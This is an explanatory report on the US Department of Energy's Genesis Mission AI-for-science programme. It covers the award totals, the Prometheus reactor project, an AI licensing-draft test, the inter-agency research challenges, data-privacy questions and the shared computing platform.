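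DOE gave the total for the mission's first year as 297 projects, although 278 and 18 add up to 296. The reason is unclear, but DOE may have added a project between the two announcements or counted one project as two.

The October awards bring the total to about $413 million, nearly $120 million more than the $293.76 million DOE had available under the RFA. The smaller figure was probably money already in hand, while the Phase II totals cover three years. DOE had told applicants that funding for later years would depend on Congress.

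The table shows how the awards could fit, assuming that DOE pays for Phase II projects in equal yearly amounts and that the July total was exactly $250 million.

| Projects | Full value ($ million) | First-year cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 277 Phase I projects from July | 190 | 190 |
| Prometheus | 60 | 20 |
| 12 Phase II projects from October | 159 | 53 |
| Six Phase I projects from October | about 4 | about 4 |
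| **Total** | **about 413** | **about 267** |

On these assumptions, the first year costs about $27 million less than DOE had available. The actual payment schedule may differ, but both rounds could have started without new money from Congress.

### What happens to the Phase I projects

The Department of Energy will review each Phase I project after at least six months and decide whether its team can compete for a Phase II award. The department says teams must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026. A team that started work on 1 August would have only four and a half months to produce results for its application.

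DOE expects to choose "only a small fraction" of the Phase I teams for Phase II, and the other projects will end. Even if only one in ten of the roughly 280 Phase I projects received a Phase II award of $6 million to $15 million, DOE would need $168 million to $420 million over three years. DOE also plans another open competition in fiscal year 2027, so these teams may have to share the money with new applicants.

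## What the 278 projects study

The Department of Energy (2026) published the list of winners on 22 July. It includes each project's title, lead scientist and institution, but no dollar amounts or subject headings. The counts below are approximate because they come from sorting the titles by subject.

| Research area | Projects | Example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| AI methods, computing and automated laboratories | 30 | Robots that handle laboratory tools |
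| Particle physics, nuclear physics and cosmology | 29 | Spotting exploding stars with a neutrino detector |
| Water, clouds and weather | 27 | Forecasting atmospheric rivers |
| Materials, chemistry and manufacturing | 27 | Controlling how resin cures in composite parts |
| Fusion and plasma | 22 | 3D printing of fusion targets |
| Quantum computing and sensing | 22 | Correcting errors in quantum computers |
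| Critical minerals | 21 | Separating rare-earth elements |
| Biology | 18 | Designing synthetic genomes |
| Underground energy | 18 | Predicting how rock fractures |
| Computer chips | 17 | Circuits modelled on the brain |
| Nuclear fission and its fuel | 11 | Recycling used reactor fuel |
| Electricity grid and data-centre power | 10 | Shifting data-centre work to suit the grid |
| Particle accelerators and light sources | 8 | Tuning an accelerator automatically |
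| Nuclear waste | 8 | Finding flaws in possible disposal sites |
| Fluid flow | 8 | Simulating turbulence |
| Nuclear weapons and non-proliferation | 0 | |
| Unclear from the title | 2 | |
| **Total** | **278** | |

Physics has the most projects, 37 of the 278, or 13 percent, if accelerators and light sources (machines that produce intense X-rays) count as physics. Fusion has twice as many projects as fission.

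Many projects fit more than one row, so differences of two or three projects between fields mean little. The University of Kentucky, for example, will study how power grids can withstand extreme wind, which DOE's Biological and Environmental Research programme classes as fluid flow.

In its summary, the Department of Energy's biological and environmental programme lists 26 projects on water and 13 on biotechnology. The department says it studies water because energy production depends on it and scientists still predict supplies poorly over periods of weeks to years.

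### Which fields get the most money

Nuclear fission receives the most money because one of its 11 projects, Prometheus, receives $60 million. The other ten should each receive $500,000 to $750,000, the Phase I range that UW–Madison (2026) also gives for its own five awards. Fission should therefore receive $65 million to $67.5 million in total, about a quarter of the roughly $250 million for the July selections, for 4 percent of the projects. At the same range per project, the 37 physics projects should receive $18.5 million to $27.8 million.

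DOE's 12 Phase II awards in October moved money toward other fields. Two are for biology, and the others include projects on fusion, geothermal energy, rare earths, particle physics, accelerators, chips and quantum computing. DOE announced only the total for the 12 awards, which averages $13.25 million per project. July's 18 biology projects could receive at most $13.5 million combined, so the number of projects in a field is a poor guide to how much money went to it.

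### Why the list has no weapons research

DOE named national security as one of the three aims of the July selections, but none of the 278 titles concerns nuclear weapons or non-proliferation. This is probably because the NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, was not one of the offices running the competition. DOE's call for proposals named its science, energy and environmental clean-up offices. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, the mission has a separate component for security uses of AI.

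The weapons laboratories still won civilian projects. Los Alamos, for example, leads one on testing nuclear fuel and another on oceans and ice, while Lawrence Livermore leads one on cosmology. Other projects have an indirect security purpose, such as reducing dependence on foreign supplies of critical minerals.

### What DOE means by an "AI-enabled scientific workflow"

The Department of Energy (DOE) said in July that the winning teams would develop and demonstrate "AI-enabled scientific workflows", but did not define the phrase. A workflow is the series of steps that takes a researcher from a question to a result. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) gives the clearest account of what DOE wants. Teams are to build AI into their workflows and then test whether it speeds up discovery, improves predictions or experiments, or produces new insights.

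Without AI, a chemist looking for better battery materials might choose 20 compounds from experience, simulate each one on a supercomputer, then make the best five and test them in a battery. With AI, a model trained on earlier results might rank 100,000 compounds. An AI agent would then simulate the top 200, and the chemist would make and test the best five. She would feed the test results back into the model to improve its next ranking.

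To show that AI helped, the chemist would also need to know how well the old method worked. For example, she could compare how many good materials each method found in a month. Without a comparison, an excellent new material would be a discovery but not evidence that AI had an advantage. She could also show a clear advantage on materials that chemists already knew, without discovering anything new.

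DOE's biological and environmental programme plans to add the teams' models, data and workflows to the mission's shared resources, so a method that works for one laboratory could save time at many others.

About 40 of the 278 project titles mention AI agents, about 20 mention foundation models, and about two dozen mention digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or place that researchers keep updating with new measurements.

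### Prometheus and the slow business of building reactors

Argonne National Laboratory, one of the four national laboratories in Prometheus, blames much of the delay in building reactors on the way the industry stores its knowledge. Teams work in separate systems and keep engineering records in formats that others cannot easily use, so they repeat old work and start almost from scratch on each new design.

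The project's data include decades of nuclear records, laboratory measurements and readings from reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, according to the laboratory's release about its partnership with the chip company Nvidia (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory also planned to use data from MARVEL, a very small reactor that was not yet running in February. Companies are adding their own designs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the main test case will be X-energy's Xe-100, a small gas-cooled reactor, and its fuel.

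The team will combine these records with existing simulation programs. BISON models how nuclear fuel behaves, Griffin models how neutrons move through a reactor core, and Pronghorn models coolant flow. Idaho and Nvidia are adapting the programs to run on Nvidia's chips so engineers can test more versions of a design in the same time.

AI agents will then pass information between the stages of a project. If an engineer made a coolant pipe thicker, an engineering agent would send the change to the people working on heat and structural strength, and a licensing agent would look for earlier regulatory decisions about similar pipes. Another agent would track the part through manufacturing and construction. Once the reactor was running, an operations agent would do routine tasks and refer complicated decisions to a human operator.

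### A test on 208 pages of licensing documents

A test that DOE announced in March 2026 shows how one of these steps could work. DOE ran it with Idaho and Argonne national laboratories, Microsoft and Everstar, a company that makes AI software for the nuclear industry. All four collaborators are now partners in Prometheus.

The test dealt with duplicated paperwork. A company can build a demonstration reactor under DOE's authority, using safety documents that follow DOE's rules. To deploy the same design commercially, it needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which requires different documents, so engineers have to rewrite much of the same information.

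Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how the team used Everstar's tool, Gordian, to do the rewriting:

1. Nuclear experts wrote instructions for each step. These told Gordian which regulations each section had to meet and required it to cite a source for what it wrote.
2. The team gave Gordian three existing safety analyses, including one for a generic gas-cooled reactor, along with NRC records and federal regulations.
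3. Gordian searched these documents for relevant passages and used them to write one chapter of a licence application. It also flagged information that was missing or inconsistent.
4. An expert reviewed the chapter for accuracy, completeness and consistency.

Gordian produced the 208-page chapter in about a day. A team of people would normally need four to six weeks, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The reviewer judged the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first draft).

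Gordian did not always distinguish a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges. If a reactor normally runs at 700 to 750 degrees and must never exceed 900, a safety document that confused the two could make a dangerous temperature look routine. Some parts of the chapter were also incomplete because the safety analyses behind it were preliminary.

The result is good evidence that AI can quickly write a usable first draft, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to get a licence. The one-day figure covers generating the chapter and excludes the experts' work on the instructions and any later corrections. DOE reported one expert's opinion rather than an error rate, and the NRC did not have to rule on the document. DOE says rounds of document review can take years, and a faster draft shortens that time only if it contains fewer mistakes or the reviewers also work faster.

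DOE planned to develop a second AI agent to check drafts against NRC guidance and a scoring system to show how far people could trust the drafts. It also wanted to repeat the work on a secure computer system, using approved safety documents from willing companies.

### How Prometheus will judge its own success

The finished product will be commercial software. Idaho National Laboratory expects to put a first production version on the Genesis Mission's shared platform by March 2027. Reactor developers and power companies will be able to rent the software through the cloud or run it on their own computers, where they can keep their designs private.

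The project's best-known goals are to halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor and the cost of operating it. Argonne's more detailed targets are to cut design and licensing time to a tenth, manufacturing time to a third, and operating staff to half. Halving the staff would not by itself halve operating costs, which also include fuel, maintenance and much else.

To see how the time targets could fit together, suppose a reactor takes ten years, an invented schedule with three parts: three years for design and licensing, three for manufacturing and four for work on the site. If Prometheus met its targets, design and licensing would take about four months and manufacturing one year. With no change on the site, the total would be about 5.3 years, close to half. But if regulators still needed most of their usual time, and design and licensing fell only to two years, the total would be seven.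 The overall goal therefore depends heavily on the NRC, which Prometheus does not control.

The team has promised to record how long each task takes, and how well people do it, before introducing AI. It will publish these baselines with its tests and data so that outsiders can repeat the comparisons. This is a sound way to measure smaller gains, such as time saved on a safety calculation. But few reactors, if any, will go from a first design to operation during the three years of the award, so nobody will be able to confirm by then whether the project has met its main goal.

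Argonne says the team has cut some engineering analysis from days to hours and shown that AI can control a simulated small reactor. It also lists a digital twin of a working reactor and an AI-designed part that engineers installed in a test reactor. These are technical advances, but none is a measured reduction in a project's length or a plant's cost.

Outside checks matter because the companies involved have a stake in the result. Companies that contribute at least $10 million in cash and other resources get a seat on the board of the project's industry consortium. An advisory board of other member companies will assess the software every quarter. These assessors belong to the consortium whose product they are judging, although Idaho calls their assessments independent. The NRC is a stricter check on the licensing work because it can refuse an application.

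The companies have pledged more than $200 million, but just over $30 million of that is cash for research at the laboratories and universities. The rest is computers, software, data and other support, whose value is harder to check.

### Five other projects and what slows their fields down

The first four projects below won Phase II awards in October, and the fifth is a small project from July. The Department of Energy described each October project in one sentence and didn't always name the bottleneck, so some of the explanations are based on how the field usually works.

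Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of SPARC, its demonstration fusion device. SPARC uses magnets to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, inside a ring-shaped chamber. Operators have to choose the magnet, heating and fuel settings for each run, and a bad choice can send the plasma into the walls.

The bottleneck in fusion experiments is trial and error on an expensive machine. Detailed simulations are too slow to test every idea between runs, so a faster AI model could help operators rule out poor settings beforehand. They would then correct the model with measurements from the device, because a model trained only on simulations would reproduce the simulations' errors. MIT leads a Phase I project on moving fusion models from simulations to real experiments.

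**A larger database of RNA structures.** The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. RNA carries genetic instructions and helps control genes, and what an RNA molecule does depends partly on its shape. Scientists want AI to predict how RNA folds, which could help them engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

AI can't do much to predict RNA structures until laboratory work produces more training data. Models that predict protein structures were trained on a huge public archive of measured structures, but the equivalent archive for RNA is far smaller. Five times as much data should help, though the gain will depend on how varied the molecules are, because a model trained on thousands of nearly identical molecules would learn little about new ones.

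MIT leads a project on lattice quantum chromodynamics, a method for calculating how quarks and gluons form particles such as protons. Physicists cannot solve the equations exactly, so they represent space and time as a grid of points, use a supercomputer to generate many possible arrangements of the quark and gluon fields, and average over them.

Computing time limits these calculations. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer, but the grid has three dimensions of space and one of time, so halving the distance between points produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as many points. The computer makes each new arrangement by slightly changing the previous one, and on a finer grid it also needs many more steps to reach one that is substantially different. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

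A Phase I project at Columbia University studies AI models that can propose more varied arrangements. The computer can calculate how probable each proposal should be under the equations and reject those that do not fit. Because of this check, a poor model slows the calculation but does not bias the result. Prometheus has no such check, because no equation can confirm that a licensing document is correct.

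**Chips for extreme conditions.** Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design microchips that work in space, under heavy radiation or at very low temperatures. Particle detectors and quantum computers need such chips, but commercial manufacturers sell too few of them to put much effort into designing them.

The main constraint is the time of specialist engineers, who have to turn a list of requirements into a circuit, simulate it, fix its faults and repeat the process, often with standard design software that assumes ordinary temperatures. Fermilab wants AI to do much of the work from "specs to silicon". As a final check, engineers have to manufacture a chip and test it in the cold or the radiation. A mistake found only then can delay the work by months, so the project needs reliable designs as much as quick ones.

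**How raindrops form.** Michigan Technological University leads one of the 13 July projects on the physics of clouds. Rain begins when droplets much smaller than a millimetre collide and merge. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks often kilometres wide, so they cannot follow single droplets and instead estimate the effect of the collisions with simplified formulas.

Simulating every droplet across a region would take far too much computing. The Michigan team will instead study collisions in a cloud chamber, a laboratory vessel where researchers can create a turbulent cloud, and use AI to explore the results alongside simulations at several scales. DOE hopes that AI models trained on such measurements can replace slow calculations in forecasts, using a fraction of the computing.

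The team includes five other institutions, among them Brookhaven National Laboratory and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Even at the Phase I maximum of $750,000, the award would average $125,000 for each of the six. In nine months they could plausibly show that an AI model matches the droplets in the chamber. Testing whether it also improves rain forecasts over a real river basin would probably have to wait for a Phase II award.

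## The national research challenges and what other agencies contribute

The 278 projects grew out of a list of 26 research challenges, all in DOE's own fields, that the department published in February 2026. By the July summit the list had 33 challenges, ten of them new. Each new challenge depends partly on another agency for work DOE does not do, such as treating patients or flying spacecraft.

### How 26 challenges became 33

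The total rose by seven, but DOE did not simply add seven challenges. Comparing February's list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, with July's, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, shows three changes:

- 22 of the February challenges continued, some with new titles or wider aims.
- The other four, all from the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, shrank to one.
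- Ten challenges were new.

The single NNSA challenge covers weapons experiments, design and production, which were split between two challenges in February. The other two NNSA challenges in February were to digitise eight decades of nuclear records and to speed up safety paperwork at weapons sites. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gave the records project its own line in a summary of the 26 challenges. In July DOE still wanted AI to use historical weapons data and complained of "document-heavy workflows", but it no longer promised an archive or automated safety reviews. It may have dropped that work or folded it into the broader challenge.

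Some of the continuing challenges expanded in scope as other agencies joined. For example, DOE's plan for cheaper buildings now also covers roads, bridges, ports and railways, and the Department of Transportation has joined it.

The count of ten is based on titles, and a stricter count might be nine. The title "Predicting Living Systems" is new, but DOE's biotechnology challenge in February already called for using AI to work out how genes shape whole organisms. FedScoop also described the additions as a mixture of new challenges and subsets of old ones.

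Six of the ten new challenges concern health or biology. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told reporters at the summit that many departments had overlapping programmes in those fields and that the expansion had been in development for months.

The teams behind the 278 projects applied in the spring, under the February list of challenges. None was responding to the new challenges, so the first money for those has to come from outside that competition.

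### Why the White House listed only 18

The White House release of 22 July describes 18 challenges, introduced with the word "include", so the list is partial. It covers eight of the ten new challenges but only nine of the 23 older ones. It omits fusion and nuclear power, although nuclear power has the largest DOE award.

That makes 17. The eighteenth title, "Stewarding America's Natural Resources", is not on the list of 33 challenges. The White House assigned it to the Department of the Interior and described it as combining data on critical minerals, water, underground energy and biology. In its own announcement, Interior tied its work to four challenges on the same subjects. The extra title is therefore best read as a label for Interior's share of those four challenges, not as a thirty-fourth.

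Neither the release nor the full list gives a budget for any challenge. The closest figure is NSF's $380 million for automated laboratories, which NSF linked to the challenge of the same name. Most other agencies announced either a single sum for several challenges or no sum.

Only a few of the challenges, including nuclear power and the electricity grid, have numerical targets, which makes the ambition of the others harder to judge. The grid target has also changed from a maximum to a minimum. In February the Department of Energy announced that AI would improve the cost and reliability of electricity by "up to 10 percent", while the July list aims for "at least 10%".

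### Which agencies work on which challenges

DOE takes part in all 33 challenges. The table combines the full list and the White House release to show the 15 that DOE shares with other agencies. HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, and VA is the Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Group | Challenge | Agencies besides DOE | New in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Causes of chronic disease | HHS, EPA, NSF | Yes |
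| Health | Drug discovery | HHS, War | Yes |
| Health | Childhood cancer | HHS | Yes |
| Health | Veterans' health | VA, HHS | Yes |
| Infrastructure and energy | Buildings and transport infrastructure | Transportation, NSF | No |
| Infrastructure and energy | Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No |
| Industry | Manufacturing with living organisms | Agriculture, HHS, War, Interior, NSF | No |
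| Discovery | Automated laboratories | HHS, NSF, NIST | No |
| Discovery | Quantum systems | War | No |
| Discovery | Predicting living systems | HHS, NSF, War, Agriculture | Yes |
| Discovery | Space mission data | NASA | Yes |
| Threats | Biological threats | HHS, NIST, War, Homeland Security, Agriculture, NSF | Yes |
| Threats | Weapons components | War | Yes |
| Threats | Understanding software | Homeland Security, War | Yes |
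| Threats | Operating in space | NASA | Yes |

For the other 18, the full list names no agency besides DOE:

- **Infrastructure and energy:** fusion, nuclear clean-up, water supply, the electricity grid and underground energy.
- **Industry:** advanced manufacturing, critical minerals, microchips and data centres.
- **Discovery:** quantum algorithms, new materials, particle accelerators and fundamental physics.
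- **Threats:** five NNSA challenges, on materials for the nuclear deterrent, nuclear emergencies, tracing nuclear material to its source, detecting weapons development abroad, and weapons research and production.

So the "whole-of-government" part of the mission is less than half of the list, and it consists mainly of the new challenges.

The biological-threats challenge involves the most agencies. Its stated purpose is to detect natural, accidental or deliberate threats early, keep dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it, and trace incidents to their origin. The Department of War and NNSA are responsible for the weapons-components challenge, which is meant to shorten the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The White House listed this challenge under industry, saying it would help American manufacturers, but the full list puts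 it under threats.

Interior's role is less settled than it appears in the table. The full list names only DOE for minerals, water and underground energy, and calls it "the only agency" with the combination of skills needed to predict water supplies. Interior calls itself "uniquely positioned to lead" on all three. Each could be right about its own part of the work, since Interior's scientists measure rivers, forecast droughts and map mineral deposits, and DOE has the computer models that could be trained on those measurements. Someone still has to decide which rivers to model and whose forecast a reservoir manager should use.

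### Laboratories and data from the science foundation

NSF is mostly paying for equipment and data that other researchers will use. It calls its 20 automated laboratories "programmable cloud laboratories". A researcher writes the instructions for an experiment as a program and sends it over the internet to a laboratory, where machines carry it out. According to NSF, the first 20 cover fields from biochemistry to metals and electronics, and several have DOE national laboratories as partners.

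The battery chemist from earlier sections could use one to look for a better electrolyte, the substance that carries charge inside a battery. Her program might have the robots mix 50 versions and measure how well each conducts, then have an AI model choose the next 50. If a round took six hours, she would have 400 results after two days without owning any robots. NSF expects researchers and students to work alongside the machines throughout, so she would still choose the question and decide which results to believe.

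The Astera Institute, the philanthropy that is adding money to the network, will work on common data formats and on publishing results quickly. Automated science depends on this work. If one laboratory records the temperature of the sample and another records the temperature of the oven, a model trained on both sets of results will partly learn the difference in how the laboratories measured temperature.

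NSF's $83 million for data infrastructure addresses a related problem, that scientific data sit in many separate collections. One award goes to the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin for a "national data fabric", software that connects those collections to the computers where researchers analyse them. According to *NSF announces $83M investment in integrated data systems and services* (2026), from CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, the awards should let scientists spend less time managing data and more time using them.

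The third part is up to $100 million for new datasets to train AI models. FedScoop compares these to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive used to train the protein-prediction models. That archive shows how useful a good dataset can be, but biologists had been adding to it for decades before the models worked, so the new datasets may also take a long time to build.

### Medical research at NIH

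NIH's part of the programme, which it calls the Bio Genesis Mission, covers six of the 33 challenges: chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer, living systems, biological manufacturing and biological threats. NIH calls all six "new", although the one on biological manufacturing is a rewritten version of DOE's February challenge on biotechnology.

NIH has stated the goal in two ways. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in July that NIH wanted to halve, within ten years, the time a discovery takes to reach patients. NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission* page says the aim is to double the pace of biomedical innovation within "five to 10 years". The two aims might be the same, but five years and ten are very different deadlines in medicine, where a new drug can take more than a decade to develop.

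The drug-discovery challenge goes further and treats halving development time as a way to double the number of new treatments, but faster development alone would raise the yearly number only temporarily. If companies start work each year on 50 drugs that will eventually succeed, and each takes ten years, 50 drugs reach patients every year. If development took five years instead, more would arrive for a while as drugs already in progress finished early, and then the number would return to 50 a year. To sustain 100 a year, companies would have to start more good candidates or have fewer of them fail during development.

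Under the challenge, researchers will use AI to look for new uses for existing drugs, whose safety is already partly known, and to spot weak candidates before expensive trials. HHS contributes its medical data and clinical trial networks, DOE its computers, and the Department of War its facilities for testing many compounds quickly. The need is greatest for rare diseases. The agencies say there are about 10,000 of them, affecting 30 million Americans, and that 95 percent have no viable treatment.

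Childhood cancers are hard to study statistically because each type has so few patients. Doctors diagnose cancer in about 15,000 American children a year, but these cancers are hundreds of different diseases. If there were 300, each would average 50 new cases a year nationwide, and few hospitals would see more than one or two of them. HHS therefore plans to train models on data from many hospitals at once, using a method called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records, which never leave the hospital, and sends only the changes in the model to a central computer. That computer combines the changes and sends back an improved version.

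### Biosecurity computing at the Department of War

The Department of War has a role in seven of the 15 shared challenges, and four of those seven are about biology or medicine. Its best-known project, the DB-FORGE computing system, is also in that field. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative* lists biotechnology, human health and biosecurity as the research areas the system will support.

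The department's partner in DB-FORGE is Lawrence Livermore. The department and NNSA opened a supercomputer for biological defence there in August 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Introduces New Supercomputer Focused on Biodefense Capabilities*. DB-FORGE may build on that machine, but the department has not said so.

Emil Michael, who runs research at the department, told the summit that he was particularly interested in quantum technology and digital twins. He also hoped for new ways to make things the US had outsourced, rather than a return to the old methods.

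### Two large archives, at Veterans Affairs and NASA

Veterans' health has the longest head start of the new challenges. VA and DOE have worked together since 2016, and a secure system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory already holds copies of VA's clinical records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program. Researchers can analyse them there with Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

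The partnership has produced more than 50 scientific papers, and the agencies say doctors have put some of its findings on suicide and prostate cancer into practice. Researchers have also trained language models on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of clinical text. The models can process more than a million tokens at a time, enough for a very long medical history, which is useful because the warning signs of a crisis may be years apart in a veteran's file.

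VA now wants better predictions of suicide, homelessness, frailty and chronic disease so that staff can offer help earlier. If a model flags 10,000 veterans as high risk but a clinic has time to call only 500, most of the benefit depends on the clinic's capacity to follow up.

NASA's archive holds more than 150 petabytes of measurements from telescopes, satellites and other missions, about half the size of the collider data that Brookhaven used for its physics model. NASA's data is difficult to combine because it came from seventy years of different instruments, whereas Brookhaven's came from one machine. A scientist who wants to compare an old satellite's readings with a new one's has to know how each was calibrated.

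The archive probably contains discoveries nobody has noticed, since astronomers have already found planets in data that others thought they had finished with. DOE will contribute computing and AI models to the search. In its other challenge, NASA wants to use AI to design and test spacecraft, and eventually the systems for a Moon base. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman mentioned propulsion beyond chemical rockets as part of the strategy.

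### Crops, roads and software

The Department of Agriculture plans its own challenge on crops. It wants AI that can combine information from germplasm (the seeds and other living material that breeders keep), field trials, images and laboratory results. CSA News' *USDA and NSF launch new AI research initiatives under the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the aim as finding useful plant traits and breeding hardier, more productive crops faster. For instance, a seed bank might hold thousands of wheat samples, more than a breeder can grow in every climate. A model that connected their genes to past harvests could help the breeder choose which 50 to plant in a dry region.

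The crop challenge is not among the 33. DOE still gave the total as 33 in November, so the Department of Agriculture either had not started the crop challenge or was running it separately. The Department of Agriculture also supplies plant, animal and microbe data to the challenge on living systems.

The Department of Transportation and DOE will work to make buildings, roads, bridges, ports and railways cheaper and longer-lasting. New construction materials need years of laboratory tests. The agencies want to replace some of that testing with simulations, and to use digital twins of existing structures to show engineers where wear is starting. Transportation's main asset is its contacts with the states, cities and port authorities that look after most of these structures and whose maintenance records the models need.

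NIST, which sets measurement standards, is helping with automated laboratories and with methods for checking orders of synthetic DNA. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that NIST also has a project with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, to evaluate AI agents for defending power grids, water systems, telephone networks and hospitals against cyberattacks.

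The Department of Homeland Security has a broader aim it calls software understanding. Much of the country's infrastructure runs on old or third-party software that its owners cannot fully inspect. Experts can work out what a program does by taking it apart by hand, but this is slow. The department wants AI agents to do much of this work and to check their conclusions with mathematical tools, because an agent's guess that a program is safe would be weak evidence by itself.

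### How four agencies would look for the causes of chronic disease

More than 40 percent of America's 73 million children, or at least 29 million, have a chronic condition, according to the July list. Scientists have little human safety data on tens of thousands of chemicals that companies use. The challenge is to find out which exposures cause which diseases, and at what age.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a solvent in drinking water causes asthma. The work might divide like this:

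1. HHS supplies the health records. Its cohort studies follow the same people for years, so researchers can see which children developed asthma and when. HHS also has measurements of chemicals in people's bodies.
2. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supplies its monitoring data, which show where and when the solvent turned up.
3. Researchers match each child's past addresses to those measurements, to estimate the child's exposure before birth, in infancy and later.
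4. Scientists with NSF funding contribute basic biology and methods for telling a cause from a coincidence. Families with polluted water may also live beside busy roads, and the traffic could be what causes the asthma.
5. DOE runs the models on its supercomputers. Its automated laboratories also test the solvent, to see whether it has any biological effect that could plausibly lead to the disease.
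6. Doctors and toxicologists at HHS judge the result, ideally after checking it against a different group of children.

Epidemiologists already do most of this for one chemical at a time. DOE's computers matter because people encounter many chemicals together. Ten thousand chemicals can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. No laboratory could test them all, so the agencies plan to simulate mixtures and use automated experiments to fill in some of the missing data.

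Searching on this scale also produces false alarms. If researchers tested 10,000 harmless chemicals for a link to asthma, using the common statistical threshold of 5 percent, about 500 would appear to be linked by chance. Using stricter thresholds and testing a second group of children would remove most of these, but wouldn't correct for the busy road. If nobody recorded the traffic, even a study of a million children would give a precise but wrong answer.

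The agencies acknowledge this difficulty. They describe the goal as moving from associations to "causal understanding" and include causal inference among the skills they expect from NSF. Establishing causation is the hardest scientific part of the plan and the part that faster computers help least.

### Privacy, consent and records that do not match

Researchers on the asthma study need to know where each child lived and when, and those details can identify a child even after a hospital has removed the name. In a town of 2,000 people, for example, there may be only one girl born in March 2015 who has a rare cancer.

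HHS has promised to connect exposures with diseases "while protecting patient privacy". NIH director Bhattacharya called scepticism about AI and patient data "healthy" and said NIH was building governance and data security into the programme "from the outset". Neither HHS nor Bhattacharya has explained how this will work for the chronic-disease challenge, for which the list mentions only "secure access" to the health cohorts.

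Two of the other health challenges suggest possible answers. VA keeps copies of its records in one protected place, next to the computer that analyses them. This makes it easy to study the records together, but a single breach could expose many people. The plan for childhood cancer is federated learning, which avoids collecting the records in one place. However, a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from, and every hospital has to prepare its data in the same way.

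For chronic disease, a mixture would probably work best. EPA's water measurements are not about individual people, so EPA could send them to where HHS keeps the health records. HHS would then match the addresses internally, and DOE would either receive only the results or run its models in a secure system like the one at Oak Ridge. None of the four agencies has announced such an arrangement.

None of the list of challenges, the White House release or NIH's July statement contains the word "consent". People who joined a heart study in 2005, for example, may not have agreed to let another department use their records to train an AI model. Some signed consent forms that allow almost any future research, while others signed narrower ones.

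American research rules generally let scientists reuse medical data without asking patients again if the patients cannot be identified. If they can be identified, an ethics board can sometimes waive consent. Adding addresses and dates makes patients easier to identify, so the data is harder to reuse without a waiver or new consent. Parents agreed on behalf of their children, but a baby who joined a study in 2008 was an adult by 2026 and may have a different view.

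The VA data used in a single project can be collected for different purposes. Veterans volunteered for the Million Veteran Program and gave blood for genetic research. The clinical records come from ordinary appointments, where patients were thinking about their own care rather than how supercomputers might use their data.

Even with permission to use every record, researchers would have trouble combining them. One study may count a child as asthmatic after a doctor's diagnosis, while another asks parents whether the child has wheezed in the past year. EPA might measure the solvent four times a year for a whole water system, and the health study might record a family's address only once every two years. If the family moved in between, the model could match the child to the wrong water system.

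The agencies acknowledge this problem. According to the July list, nobody has ever combined the environmental, biological and health evidence on a large scale, and the evidence for finding new uses of drugs sits in "disconnected systems that cannot be queried together". NSF's data fabric should make such data easier to find and move, but doctors and statisticians will still have to go through the studies one by one and agree on definitions, such as what counts as asthma. Older studies may lack the information they need.

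## The shared computing and data platform

The Department of Energy (DOE) would supply the computers for the asthma study and every other joint challenge through the American Science and Security Platform, its main offering to other agencies. Several parts of the platform worked by late 2026, but the teams behind the 278 projects were starting with only one, a gateway to AI language models.

In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), President Trump listed six things the platform should provide:

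- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents and other software for analysing results and automating research
- tools for prediction, simulation and design
- foundation models for particular sciences
- secure access to public and private datasets
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

Two of DOE's December 2025 awards pay for the core of the platform. Four national laboratories received $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which connects the computers and data, and Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which builds scientific models and related tools. The two awards make up about 22 percent of the $320 million DOE awarded that month. Zhang reports that the tax and spending law of July 2025, which funded some of the awards, gave DOE $150 million for scientific AI, mostly to clean and prepare data.

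### One entrance to many computers

A scientist who wants to use supercomputers at two national laboratories normally needs two accounts and has to learn two sets of commands and copy files between the laboratories. The American Science Cloud is software meant to hide those differences. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes a design that "federates rather than centralizes", meaning that the machines stay at the laboratories that run them.

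The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes the project as a cloud-like layer over computers and networks that DOE already had, which explains how DOE could promise a national platform for $40 million, a small fraction of the price of one large supercomputer. He notes that Congress funded it four months before the Genesis Mission began. He also says that, despite its name, it has "virtually nothing to do" with commercial cloud companies. That is true of the supercomputers, but ModCon runs one of its tools on Amazon's cloud.

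The table shows the four machines DOE teams used in the platform's early tests. The speeds come from the standard test used for the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.

| Machine | Laboratory | Speed (exaflops) | Use in tests by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 1.35 | AI agents submitted jobs |
| Aurora | Argonne | 1.01 | Ran a large language model |
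| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | 0.08 | AI agents submitted materials simulations |
| Polaris | Argonne | 0.03 | AI agents trained models |

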